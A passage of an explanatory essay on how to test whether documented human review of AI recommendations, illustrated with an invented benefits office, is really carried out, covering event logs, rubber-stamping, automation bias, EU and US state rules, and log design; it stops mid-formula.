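# Checking whether documented human oversight of AI is actually carried out

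## The written review step and the work actually done

A human review step is a point in a workflow where a person must check an AI system's output, before or after it takes effect. Hospitals, lenders, software companies and public agencies write such steps into their procedures. The deployer is the organisation that uses the AI system and is responsible for the review, and the reviewer is the person who must check the output. A deployer can show anyone its written procedure, but determining whether reviewers follow it requires other evidence.

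*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), written partly in response to the EU's legal requirement of human oversight for high-risk AI, defines such oversight as a deliberate activity with two parts. People monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when something in it calls for action. Someone who can see a bad recommendation but has no power to change it does only the first part. Gaube and colleagues warn that this arrangement, responsibility without agency, creates an illusion of human control. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, says in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) that a person may intervene by overriding, suspending or disregarding an automated output. Below, "override" means any decision by a reviewer that departs from the AI's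 recommendation.

Review steps differ in when the person acts. The European Commission, in its 2020 white paper on AI, described three arrangements:

- **Approval before the act.** The output has no effect until a person has reviewed and validated it. The Commission's example is the rejection of an application for social security benefits.
- **Review after the act.** The output takes effect at once, but a person can review it later, as with an automated rejection of a credit card application.
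- **Monitoring with power to stop.** A person watches the system while it runs and can shut it down, as with a stop button in a driverless car.

What an outsider can check depends on when the review happens. If a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, every case should have a review completed by then, so a missing or late review is plainly a fault. Review afterwards may cover only a sample, so a case that nobody reviewed may be in order. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) points out that harm may already have occurred by the time a sampled review finds the mistake. Live monitoring is harder still to check, because a monitor may have no reason to intervene for weeks, and a month without interventions doesn't show whether the monitor was attentive or absent.

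### A benefits office and its event log

Take an invented benefits office that has chosen approval before the act. An AI system reads claims and recommends refusing some of them. The office's written procedure for those cases has four steps:

1. The AI system issues its recommendation.
2. The reviewer opens the claimant's file.
3. The reviewer records a decision, which may follow the recommendation or override it.
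4. The office sends the claimant a notice of the decision.

In one month the system recommends refusal in 1,000 cases. If the office follows its procedure, it completes 1,000 reviews that month, each before the notice goes out.

The office's software keeps an event log, which is a time-stamped record of actions, each tied to a case, an activity and usually a person or system. A case is one item of work, here one claim. Five consecutive rows of the log might look like this:

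| Time | Case | Activity | Person or system | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02:11 | 0417 | Recommendation issued | AI system | Refuse |
| 09:14:05 | 0417 | File opened | Reviewer 12 | |
| 09:16:30 | 0418 | Recommendation issued | AI system | Refuse |
| 09:20:41 | 0417 | Decision recorded | Reviewer 12 | Refuse; box "I have reviewed this file" ticked |
| 11:00:00 | 0417 | Notice sent | Mailing system | Refusal |

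Rows from different cases arrive mixed together, so the first step is to sort them. *Extracting and Pre-Processing Event Logs* (2022) defines a trace as all the events that belong to one case, in order of time. Four of the rows form the trace of case 0417. The third row starts the trace of case 0418, which is still waiting for its reviewer. According to the same text, when two events in a case have the same time-stamp, either order is a valid trace. If the office's software had kept only the hour, nobody could tell from the times whether the decision in case 0417 came before or after the file was opened.

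With R for the recommendation, O for the opening of the file, D for the decision and N for the notice, the trace of case 0417 is ⟨R, O, D, N⟩. *Evaluating Conformance Measures in Process Mining using Conformance Propositions (Extended version)* (2019) treats a whole log as a collection of such sequences, with a raised number for how many cases share each one. A month without a single departure from the procedure would then be

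[⟨R, O, D, N⟩¹⁰⁰⁰].

The notation is handy for counting, but its simplicity comes from leaving out times and names. Case 0417 had a dwell time (the recorded time between the opening of a case and the decision on it) of 6 minutes and 36 seconds, but a case with a dwell time of four seconds would have the same four letters.

The ticked box in the fourth row is an attestation, a person's recorded statement that a review took place. The software writes other entries in the log, such as "file opened" when a file opens, but the tick is the reviewer's own account of what they did.

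### Performed, skipped or rubber-stamped

A required review can be performed, skipped or rubber-stamped. A reviewer performs it by examining the case closely enough to notice an error if there is one, and then deciding. A review is skipped if it did not take place before the decision took effect. Where approval is required before the act, a review done the day after the notice went out counts as skipped, because it came too late to protect the claimant. A reviewer rubber-stamps a case by recording an approval without examining the case closely enough to notice an error.

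Rubber-stamping describes what happened and doesn't imply a motive. Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum on constitutional law, describes overseers who become rubber stampers because they are "unable – or perhaps unwilling" to evaluate the system critically. The claimant is in the same position either way. The EDPS goes further and considers a decision to be in effect automated when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. It borrows the term "quasi-automation" for such cases.

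A log that captures all four steps usually shows when a review was skipped, because the trace is ⟨R, D, N⟩, with no file opened, or the notice comes before the decision. It may not show when a review was rubber-stamped. In the six and a half minutes that reviewer 12 spent on case 0417, the reviewer may have compared the income figure in the recommendation with the payslips in the file, found that they matched, and confirmed the refusal. Or the reviewer may have opened the file, taken a phone call, come back and clicked "refuse". In both cases the log rows would be identical to the second, and the box would be ticked. If the recommendation was right, the outcome for the claimant would also be the same.

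Under this definition, whether a reviewer examined a case "enough to notice an error" depends partly on what would have happened if there had been one. Most cases handled by a reasonably accurate system contain no error, so a single correct refusal, however well documented, can't show whether the reviewer was careful or on the phone.

Software developers know the problem from code review, where a colleague must approve a proposed change before it joins the main program. In the essay *The Merge Is the Signature*, the developer Voss lists three ways a change can come to be recorded as "approved and merged": somebody read and understood it, somebody opened four hundred lines late in the afternoon and clicked, or an automatic rule merged it and nobody looked. The third is worse than a rubber stamp because the review was skipped, yet later readers take the entry for an approval. Even a skipped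 review can escape notice when the record does not show that software, rather than a person, acted.

Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün (2024), in *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* ("LGTM" stands for "looks good to me"), studied proposed changes in five large software projects and found that 64.7% of them had reviews without a single comment. Manual inspection found superficial review 3.5 times as often among the reviews without comments as among those with comments. Changes reviewed without comment also tended to have more edits after approval, so the reviewer might never have seen some of the final code. Missing comments can hint at superficial review across a group of reviews, but they are a poor basis for judging any one of them. A careful reader with no objection may write nothing, and some of the commented reviews were superficial too. The study also found no significant difference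 between the two groups in how often the associated issues had to be reopened.

The amount of visible activity is a doubtful measure of attention, as the interviews in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) show. The 12 participants, all regular users of generative AI, discussed occasions when they had accepted its output without evaluating it carefully. They described prompting, approving and asking for fixes while caring only whether the end result worked. A long exchange could consist of little more than "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever had failed. Dissanayake and colleagues also point out that someone who hardly clicks may be reading carefully. Because the interviews cover only 12 people's recollections of their own habits, they cannot show how common any of this is among appointed reviewers.

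Automation bias, a widely studied cause of poor review, is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers two kinds of error. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the system failed to flag it, such as when the AI overlooks a payslip and the reviewer does too. In a commission error, the person follows bad advice. For example, the AI recommends refusal based on an outdated income figure, and the reviewer refuses. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people may do this because they overlook cues that would reveal the error or because they think the system is a better judge than they are, and the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.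 Experiments have measured how often reviewers defer to the AI. Automation bias differs from rubber-stamping, because a reviewer can read the whole file, notice the outdated figure and still defer to the AI. The review then took place but failed. A reviewer who has no faith in the AI can also approve forty cases without reading them because the working day is about to end.

### Work as imagined and work as done

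Ergonomics, the study of people at work, has two terms to describe the gap between a procedure and what people do. Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, uses "work-as-imagined" for people's assumptions about how work should be done, and "work-as-done" for how someone actually does it, in one case or routinely. The idea goes back to French ergonomics of the 1950s. An extract on the site For Work / Against Work quotes Ombredane, writing in 1955, as saying that any analysis of work must cover both what workers do and how they do it. The benefits office's four steps deal almost entirely with what to do, rather than how to do it.

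Hollnagel argues that procedures go wrong in a predictable way because the people who write them typically do so away from the workplace and without up-to-date knowledge of it. A procedure for the benefits office could easily require more reading time than reviewers have. If a proper reading takes six minutes, 1,000 cases a month need 100 hours. If the office has set aside only 40 hours, reviewers have an average of 2.4 minutes for each file, whatever the procedure requires.

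The EDPS describes two cases of the same gap in public bodies. Australia's Robodebt scheme used income data to issue debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but investigations found that many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. Poland's employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Its advisers had the authority to override the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The written procedure would not have revealed the problem in either country, because it included a person with the power to intervene at the right step.

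Hollnagel treats such gaps as a source of information about the work and does not regard every one as misconduct. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams likewise compare expected and actual work without insisting that one is right and the other wrong. This approach is useful for reading logs. Suppose a reviewer in the benefits office studies the documents in a separate archive and opens the official file only to enter the decision. The log will show a dwell time of ten seconds for a thorough review, and the log or the procedure needs correcting. But a review step is also an assurance to claimants that somebody looks at a refusal before it reaches them, and explaining the reviewer's workload does not help a claimant whose file nobody read. A deviation, meaning a point at which a trace departs from the procedure, should therefore be explained before anyone assigns blame, but it still counts as a deviation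 once explained.

An attestation is neither the written review step nor the work actually done. Shorrock (2020), in *Three spaces for work-as-disclosed*, adds the term "work-as-disclosed" for what people say or write about work. This tends to differ from the work itself because people lack knowledge of it, find it hard to describe or fear the consequences of disclosure. A tick under "I have reviewed this file" is work-as-disclosed, and fear is an obvious reason to tick it, since leaving the box empty would mean admitting that the review was not done. Reviewers can also tick the box in good faith because they have not noticed that they stopped evaluating. Several of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed did not realise they had stopped until an output visibly failed. One realised it on finding that an article the AI had cited did not exist.

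*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) states the general rule that declaring human oversight does not prove it takes place. It calls instead for evidence such as correction rates, reasons for rejection and time spent on review, combined with a close reading of individual cases. For the benefits office, the inquiry has to answer two questions, which need different evidence.

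If the review step took place in each of the 1,000 cases, the log should show that the file was opened and that someone entitled to make the decision recorded it before the notice went out. Conformance checking compares the recorded traces with a model of the procedure, and can show whether the step took place to the extent that the log is complete and accurate.

Traces and signatures cannot show whether a review was real. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) observes that recorded human acceptance does not by itself establish that the accepted item is correct. The evidence has to concern what reviewers notice and change. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". That conclusion would be hasty after ten cases, since the reviewer may not have encountered an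 error yet, but it is much harder to dispute after 1,000, even if the office has a complete trace for every case.

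## Turning the written duty into statements that can be tested

The benefits office's website summarizes its four-step procedure for claimants in one sentence: "A caseworker reviews every refusal." This is too vague for any event log to contradict, because it leaves open who counts as a caseworker, what a review consists of, and whether the review has to come before the notice. To test the promise, the office needs statements that each trace either satisfies or violates. It can take some of their content from the law, since several rules now describe what a human review must involve, though few are precise enough to compare with a log as they stand.

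### European law

The EU's AI Act classes systems that help decide who receives public benefits as high-risk. The relevant articles are Article 14 on human oversight, Article 26 on the deployer's duties, and Articles 12 and 19 on logs. None of them applies to the benefits office yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment, education and essential public services, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain all four articles.

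Under Article 14, the provider of an AI system, usually the company that developed it, must supply it so that the people overseeing it "are enabled" to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reprints the article in full. Article 14 does not oblige anyone to look at every output. A provider might comply even if the overseers never used their power to override its system. The promise to review every refusal therefore comes from the office, which has to define it.

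Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement that two people confirm a match before any action is already close to something that can be tested with a log. It does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

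Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 19 sets the same six-month minimum for providers, and Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime.

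These logging duties leave two gaps for anyone who wants to check a review. First, the duties cover the AI system's events, but the reviewer in the benefits office opens files and records decisions in case-management software, which may be a separate product from another supplier. Remote biometric identification is the only use for which Article 12 expressly requires the log to identify the people who verified the results, so the office could hold a lawful log of 1,000 recommendations with no entry about a reviewer. Second, the retention period is short. If a claimant challenges a refusal after eight months, the office may already have deleted the relevant rows, unless another law requires it to keep them longer.

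Technical standards should eventually fill in some of the detail. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a framework that includes prEN 18229-1, on logging, and prEN 18229-3, on human oversight, which has a clause on testing for automation bias ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). White & Case noted in July 2026 that many of the standards for high-risk systems were still in development, which was one reason for the delay. Following a draft gives a provider no legal presumption of conformity, because that applies only once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal. Testing for automation bias would show whether overseers give in to it, while Article 14 requires only that they can remain aware of it.

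The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. Its Article 22 gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A deployer can therefore avoid Article 22 by showing that a human took part, but European data protection authorities have long held that token involvement is not enough. They say the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, but White & Case reported in July 2026 that they were still under negotiation.

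A dispute between Uber and several of its drivers shows how much can depend on evidence of human involvement. Uber had deactivated the drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. The drivers argued that software had made the decisions, and Uber replied that a specialist team had investigated each case. The Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's explanation in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding in April 2023 because it considered the human involvement little more than symbolic. Uber had not proved that its staff had contributed anything of substance.

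### Colorado and California

Colorado has gone furthest in stating what such proof should contain. Its law, SB 26-189, covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which is software that processes personal data and produces an output for use in important decisions about people. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The main duties arise only if the output "materially influences" a decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). The Colorado General Assembly exempted tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reviewer, as long as they produce no score, recommendation or similar inference that materially influences the result.

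The rules that the Attorney General adopted on 19 November 2026 place the burden on the deployer to show that its staff made up their own minds. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted text, which presumes material influence when the system produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". In the benefits office, where the reviewer sees the recommendation before opening the file, a rule like this would apply to all 1,000 cases.

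One of the examples in the rules concerns a hiring manager who reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption still holds, because the manager saw the score during the decision. The manager can probably rebut it by producing evidence of the review. A manager who simply hires the top name on a ranked list cannot. According to Staney, the evidence that counts includes:

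- an independent review or analysis of substantial information other than the AI output;
- the time reasonably necessary to carry it out;
- the authority to conduct such a review, and expertise in the subject;
- a decision that was not consistent with the AI output.

The last item does not help with the refusals that claimants are most likely to contest. If the AI recommended refusal and the reviewer refused, the decision matches the output, so the office would have to rely on the other evidence. The office might also have the software withhold its recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a provisional decision. The log could then show that the reviewer reached a view without seeing the recommendation.

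*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, criticised an earlier version of the presumption. In the interim draft of October 2026, it applied when the output was "consistent with the outcome" of the decision. Crenshaw argued that this would cover a trained reviewer who reached the same conclusion independently, so the draft confused correlation with causation and penalised accurate tools. Crenshaw is right about the statistics. If the benefits office's AI is right in 95% of cases, a perfect reviewer agrees with it in 95% of cases, and agreement in any one case doesn't show whether the AI influenced the reviewer. But a presumption only determines who has to produce evidence, and the deployer holds the logs. In the adopted hiring example, the stated reason for the presumption is that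 the manager saw the score.

Colorado also gives people a right to request human review after an adverse decision, separate from the review that might rebut the presumption. The deployer must confirm the request within 10 days and complete the review within 45, and AI "may not assist" in it. The adopted rules specify when a company can decline a request, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

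Courts may not test these rules for some time. In early December 2026, Staney described them as adopted but not yet final. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation. A court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI has also suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. If a deployer lost the argument over the presumption, the law's duties would apply to its tool, but the loss would not mean that the deployer had discriminated against anyone.

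California's regulations, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, define human involvement more compactly. They cover a system only if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan lists three conditions for that involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The regulations apply only to businesses above certain thresholds of size or data use and do not cover decisions about public benefits, so they would not apply to an office like the invented one. The definition is still a useful model because a reviewer who reads only the recommendation does not meet the requirement to analyse other relevant information.

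Under the GDPR and both state laws, a deployer that can show genuine human review avoids some or all of its obligations. It therefore has a reason to make a weak review sound stronger than it was, so everyone else has reason to want evidence beyond the deployer's own description.

### Which requirements a log can test

Much of what these rules require concerns what goes on in the reviewer's mind, which no log can record. The table sorts the main requirements by how far a well-kept log could show whether they were met.

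| Requirement | Where it appears | What a log can show |
|---|---|---|
| **A log can test it** | | |
| Review comes before the decision takes effect | The office's procedure; Article 14 for biometric matches | The order of events |
| An authorised person decides | Article 26; California; Colorado | Who recorded the decision, for comparison with a list of authorised staff |
| Review on request meets its deadlines | Colorado | Days from request to confirmation and completion |
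| A second person confirms | Article 14 for biometric matches | Two different people's entries before the action |
| **A log can test it in part** | | |
| The reviewer had enough time | Colorado | Hours on duty, number of cases and dwell time, but not how the reviewer used the time |
| The reviewer considered other information | California; Colorado; GDPR guidance | Which documents the reviewer opened, but not whether they read them |
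| The reviewer gave reasons | The office's procedure, if it requires them | Whether there is a text and whether it repeats others, but not whether it explains the decision |
| **A log cannot test it** | | |
| The reviewer is competent | Article 26; Colorado; GDPR guidance | At most, the date of a training course |
| The reviewer understands the system and its limits | Article 14; California | Nothing direct |

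An office's own records can't fully test some of these entries. The software's permission settings record who is formally authorised to override it, but not whether they can do so in practice. A log would have listed Poland's employment advisers as authorised even where their managers forbade overrides. In a two-person check, the log can show that two accounts confirmed a match one after the other, but not whether the second person looked at the image or only at the first person's tick. Colorado's ban on AI assistance in a requested review can be tested only within the office's own systems, since a reviewer could consult a chatbot on a private phone.

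Time is the most useful of the partly testable requirements, because too little of it can rule out a proper review. If reviewers have only 2.4 minutes per file and a proper reading takes six, the office could not have read all 1,000 files properly, whatever the individual traces look like. Having enough time, however, does not show that reviewers used it to read the files.

Competence may become harder for outsiders to verify. The AI Act originally required deployers to ensure that the staff who operate their systems had a sufficient level of AI literacy. According to White & Case, the 2026 amendments only require deployers to take measures to support the development of that literacy. A deployer can now meet the duty by running a course, and an auditor can tell little from an attendance list about what the reviewers learned.

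### Five constraints for the benefits office

The sentence "A caseworker reviews every refusal" can now give way to exact constraints. R, O, D and N again stand for recommendation, opening, decision and notice. Write t(D) for the time of the decision and p(D) for the person who recorded it, and likewise for the other events. For every case in which the office sends a refusal notice:

1. **Decision before notice.** Someone recorded a refusal in the same case before the notice went out: t(D) < t(N).
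2. **File opened by the decision-maker.** The person who recorded the decision opened the file after the AI issued its recommendation and before deciding: t(R) < t(O) < t(D), and p(O) = p(D).
3. **Authorised reviewer.** On the day of the decision, p(D) was on the office's list of people entitled to refuse claims, and was not a software account.
4. **Nothing new since the review.** No new document or recommendation entered the case between t(O) and t(N). If one did, a reviewer opened the file again and recorded a fresh decision before the notice.
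5. **Second reviewer for stopped payments.** If the refusal ends a payment that the claimant already receives, a second authorised person, different from p(D), also opened the file and recorded a refusal before the notice.

In case 0417, reviewer 12 opened the file and recorded the refusal, both after the recommendation and before the notice, so the case satisfies "decision before notice" and "file opened by the decision-maker". Checking whether reviewer 12 was authorised requires a staff list that is outside the log. The log has no entry for incoming documents, so we cannot tell whether anything new arrived before the notice went out. The case's four rows also don't show whether the claim was new or concerned an existing payment. Writing the constraints has exposed these three missing pieces of data, and it is better for the office to discover them before it needs the log than during an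 audit.

Suppose that reviewer 12 had opened the file and reviewer 7 had recorded the decision. The trace would still be ⟨R, O, D, N⟩, as in a case without fault, but the case would break the constraint that the decision-maker opens the file. The explanation could be innocent, such as reviewer 12 describing the case to a colleague whose computer was free. The deviation would still need explaining because, going by the log, reviewer 7 refused a claim without seeing it.

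Several of these constraints are policy choices that do not follow from the original sentence. Nothing in "a caseworker reviews every refusal" determines what should happen if a payslip arrives ten minutes after the decision. The requirement for a second reviewer is based on the AI Act's rule for biometric matches, but Article 14 does not impose it on a benefits office, and an office with few staff might reasonably leave it out. Managers, caseworkers and lawyers have to make these choices, because a data analyst who makes them alone while writing a query is setting the office's policy without meaning to.

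The opening condition, "for every case in which the office sends a refusal notice", needs as much care as the constraints themselves. If 30 of the 1,000 claimants withdraw before anyone decides, a simple count would show 970 reviews for 1,000 recommendations and suggest that the office missed 3% of them, although no refusal took effect in those 30 cases. Leaving out real refusals is a more dangerous mistake than counting cases without one. If the office sometimes stops a payment without sending a notice, the case contains no N, none of the constraints applies to it, and the test shows no deviation. The condition should therefore refer to whatever gives the refusal its effect, which for an existing payment may be an entry in the payment system.

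A short time between opening a case and deciding it works better as a reason to look at the case than as a breach in its own right. A sixth constraint could set a minimum of two minutes, and a log can test that exactly. But a reviewer who knows the rule can leave the file open for two minutes while doing something else, and a reviewer who has studied the documents in a separate archive would fail after doing the job properly. A compulsory statement of reasons has the same limitation, because the log can confirm that the field contains text, but reviewers can paste the same sentence into 400 cases.

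### A checklist or a test of effectiveness

A reviewer could satisfy all five constraints in every case and still never notice an error. How much this matters for compliance depends on what an auditor has to establish. Langer and colleagues describe a range of approaches. At one end, auditors turn Article 14 into a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether the system has a stop button. At the other end, auditors test whether oversight works by having overseers monitor the system for a set period and recording whether they detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override the right decisions.

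Checklists cost little, auditors already use them for other kinds of software, and they tell a deployer in advance what it must do. Crenshaw, of the Chamber, made a related argument that Colorado's October draft rule demanded more than the statute, which requires only that a trained person with authority to override the decision conduct the requested review. The Chamber represents companies that would have to pay for stricter rules, but small deployers also benefit from predictability. Langer and colleagues expect legal uncertainty to burden small businesses without a compliance department the most, and think it could discourage them from using AI at all.

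A checklist can record success where there is none. One sample item is that the overseer "has been made aware" of the tendency to over-trust AI. A ten-minute slide show would satisfy it, and so would a warning that the overseer soon forgets. Adding items on the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift doesn't clearly solve this, because the list has no natural end and every item would still describe the conditions for good oversight instead of its results.

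Empirical testing measures the results. It fits the stated aim of Article 14, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it can show which of several designs helps reviewers most. But Langer and colleagues point out that it needs people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, that findings from one setting may not hold in another, and that a reliable conclusion often takes several studies. It is also unclear how often to repeat a test, for instance whether to do so after each update of the AI system or each change of staff.

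It can also be hard to decide which outputs are wrong. No system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so testers may disagree about whether an overseer should have intervened. For the benefits office, this depends on the type of claim. Anyone would call an outdated income figure an error, but whether a claimant made "reasonable efforts" to find work is a matter of judgement on which two careful reviewers may differ.

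The five constraints fall somewhere between these approaches. They concern procedure, as a checklist does, and don't show whether reviewers catch mistakes. But they test what people did in each of the 1,000 cases, while a typical checklist item would confirm only that the office has a review procedure. They also take little work to repeat every month once the data exist. An office that fails them doesn't need an experiment to learn that its oversight is deficient.

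Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for instance by turning to empirical testing when a checklist gives no sufficiently clear result. That rule would miss the worst case, an office whose reviewers open every file, wait a little and approve whatever the AI recommends, because that office would clearly pass the checklist. The stakes are a better basis for deciding when to test. Where a wrong refusal can leave someone without income, an office with a clean log should still test whether its reviewers catch errors. This need not be a full experiment, since the office can place a modest number of cases with known errors in the ordinary queue.

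The office should also set the pass mark before anyone looks at the data. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, and a later audit can be used to justify whatever arrangement it finds as the best possible option. Suppose the office writes down in March that reviewers should correct at least 80% of wrong refusals, and a test in April finds that they correct 45%. The office has failed by its own standard, whereas if it had waited until May to choose the figure, it might have accepted 45%.

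## Recording the events that the test needs

The benefits office can apply its five constraints only to events that its software has recorded, and most of these events leave no other trace. If the software didn't store which documents were on reviewer 12's screen at 09:15, an auditor can't find that out a year later. The office therefore has to decide what to log before it runs any test.

### Ten fields

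The four rows of case 0417 contain only part of what the tests need. A usable log has at least these ten fields:

| Field | What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Case identifier | The claim number, or a key that leads to it, in every system | Nobody can assemble the trace |
| Model version | The version and settings of the AI system at that moment | Nobody can tell which update introduced an error |
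| Recommendation shown | What appeared on the reviewer's screen, and when | The reviewer may have decided before or after seeing it |
| Evidence shown | Which documents were on screen, and in which version | An auditor may blame the reviewer for missing a payslip that arrived later |
| Reviewer identity | A personal account | The constraints on who opened and who decided become meaningless |
| File opened | Account, document and time, for opening and closing | An unread file looks like a read one |
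| Decision | Refuse or grant, with the time | The review has no end point |
| Reason | The text, and whether software drafted it | A generated reason passes for the reviewer's own |
| Override | The recommendation and the decision, stored separately | A decision that overwrites the recommendation erases the override |
| Time of effect | The moment after which nobody could stop the refusal | A late review looks punctual |

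An AI system's own log normally records the recommendation it issued, but not its display to the reviewer. In case 0417, the system issued its recommendation at 09:02:11, but no row records when it was displayed to reviewer 12. If the office decides to hide recommendations until reviewers have recorded a provisional view, it can prove it did so only by logging the display as a separate event.

*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) reviews more than 25 formats for recording automated decisions. None of them covers the model, the rules, the links between systems and the human intervention together, so the paper proposes one that does. Each decision gets one record with ten compulsory fields, including a yes-or-no entry for whether a human override occurred. The reviewer's identifier and reason are compulsory only if the answer is yes, or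 if the record classes the whole decision as a human one. If a reviewer checks an automated decision and does not override it, the record therefore need not show who reviewed it or why they left it unchanged.

Suppose the office logs each AI recommendation as the decision and its reviewers confirm 950 of the 1,000. It could then have 950 valid records that don't identify a reviewer, and these are the cases that reviewers could have rubber-stamped. A better arrangement, which the schema allows, is to write one record for the recommendation and a second, linked record for the reviewer's decision. The second record is classed as human, so it must identify the reviewer and give a reason even when the reviewer agrees with the AI.

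No general legal list of fields exists for a system like the office's. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes a tool for finding gaps in AI Act compliance, counts a log as deficient if it lacks the operator's identity, the output, a reference to the input, or a link to the system's version. It calls such fields mandatory, but *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that the Act's itemised minimum applies only to remote biometric identification. The draft European standard on logging was open for public comment until 20 August 2026 and may eventually supply a list. For now, the office has to write its own and can't leave this to its supplier. As IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* notes, a provider can hand over instructions and test results, but the deployer still needs evidence of what happened in its own workplace.

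### Joining three logs

The ten fields are rarely stored in one place. In *No AI Without PI!*, Van der Aalst (2025) identifies scattered data as a recurring obstacle in process mining, the analysis of event logs, because the information can be spread across dozens of systems. The benefits office has only three sources. The AI system's log holds recommendations and model versions, the case-management system holds decisions, reasons and notices, and the document store's access log shows which account opened which file.

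To join them, an analyst would go through these steps:

1. Match the identifiers. The AI log may use a request number, which the case system stores next to the claim number, while the access log has only a folder name.
2. Convert all times to one time zone and correct for known clock errors.
3. Match the accounts, since "rev12" in one system may be an email address in another.
4. Merge the rows, sort them by case and time, and count every row that matched nothing.

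If the count in the last step finds 30 recommendations with no matching decision, the office may have skipped 30 reviews, or the case system may have dropped 30 request numbers. An analyst who deletes the unmatched rows without reporting them removes the cases that an audit should examine.

Even when every row matches, the joined log can be wrong about who did what. If three reviewers share the account "team3", the log always shows the same person opening the file and deciding, so the office passes that constraint even if one reviewer opened the file and another decided. Sharing an account can also make the office wrongly fail the second-reviewer constraint, because two colleagues appear as one person. If one person has two accounts, the office can pass that constraint without a second reviewer.

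A join can also fail because a row has disappeared. In a companion paper, *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), Solozobov describes evidence gaps that arise when subsystems keep logs in different formats and for different periods. If the AI supplier deletes its rows sooner than the office does, an office investigating a late complaint will find the decision but not the AI's recommendation. These gaps are harder to repair when the supplier is an outside organisation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that data-protection duties often span several organisations, which have no shared mechanism for combining their evidence.

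Some logs never recorded who the reviewer was. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, followed an AI startup with about ten people in development and related roles. Its products are not high-risk under the AI Act, but its leadership wanted to prepare. Two developers spent about 32 person-hours over two working days installing Langfuse, an open-source tool that records the inputs and outputs of language models. The engineers soon found it useful for tracing errors that customers reported. But they had set it up to track use by tenant, meaning the customer organisation, not by individual user. If the benefits office had been a customer, the log would have shown that someone there used the system at 09:20, but not who.

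Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos write that closing this gap would require changes to the login and logging systems and might conflict with data privacy. They don't report how much work this would take, so the 32 hours cover only a log that doesn't show who reviewed anything. This is one small company, but the reason for the gap is probably common. The developers wanted a tool for debugging, and to debug a wrong answer they needed the prompt and the output far more than the user's name.

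### When the clocks disagree

Differences between clocks matter most for fast reviews. Suppose a reviewer opens a file at 10:05:00 and decides at 10:05:20, but the document store's clock is 45 seconds ahead. The joined log puts the decision at 10:05:20 and the opening at 10:05:45, so the reviewer seems to have refused the claim before opening the file. If the clock is 45 seconds behind, a reviewer who decided first and opened the file afterwards can appear to have followed the procedure.

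*Partial Order Resolution of Event Logs for Process Conformance Checking* (van der Aa, Leopold and Weidlich, 2020) discusses this problem and the related problem of hospital staff sometimes recording all their work at the end of a shift. In the paper's example, six steps in a patient's treatment have times rounded to the hour. The steps in each of two pairs share an hour, so four orders are possible, and only one follows the hospital's procedure.

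Their solution is to give each possible order φ of a trace σ a probability P(φ), estimated from the other traces in the log. The conformance of the trace with the model M is then the weighted sum

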